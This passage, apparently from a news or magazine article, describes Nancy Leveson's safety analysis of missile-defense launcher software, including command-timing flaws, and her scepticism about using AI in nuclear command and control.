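Leveson's method for finding such problems revealed one very similar to the 1979 alarm. In 2005 the Missile Defense Agency used it to look for ways that American interceptors, which destroy incoming missiles, might launch by accident. A published example, based on a fictional version of the system, includes a launcher that reports whether it is connected to a simulator or to live interceptors. The report takes a moment to arrive, and if operators send a test command during that delay, the command can reach the live launcher.

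In another example, a computer classifies an object as a threat and sends a command to enable the launcher, then reclassifies the object as friendly and sends a command to disable it. The two commands travel by different channels. If the first is delayed, it can arrive after the second and leave the launcher enabled, even though the computer corrected its error in time. An officer who recognised a false alarm and tried to withdraw an order could run into the same problem.

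Leveson thought some software could be made reliable. The Space Shuttle's flight software had very few errors because NASA supervised the work closely and insisted on detailed requirements before anyone wrote code. She wanted the same discipline for nuclear command, along with simpler designs. But she conceded that software could no longer be kept out of critical functions, which makes her ban on AI harder to maintain than it sounds. Officials would have to decide, program by program, what counts as AI and how close to the president's decision it may come.

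Leveson's demand for assurance is most convincing for a program that could launch missiles, because a single error could not be undone. It is less convincing for a program that only flags suspicious radar tracks, provided officers can still see the raw data and have time to look at it. Leveson doubted the Pentagon would show such restraint. She thought people often adopt AI because it is "sexy" and fun, and because those who do not understand it "assume it will provide miracles".
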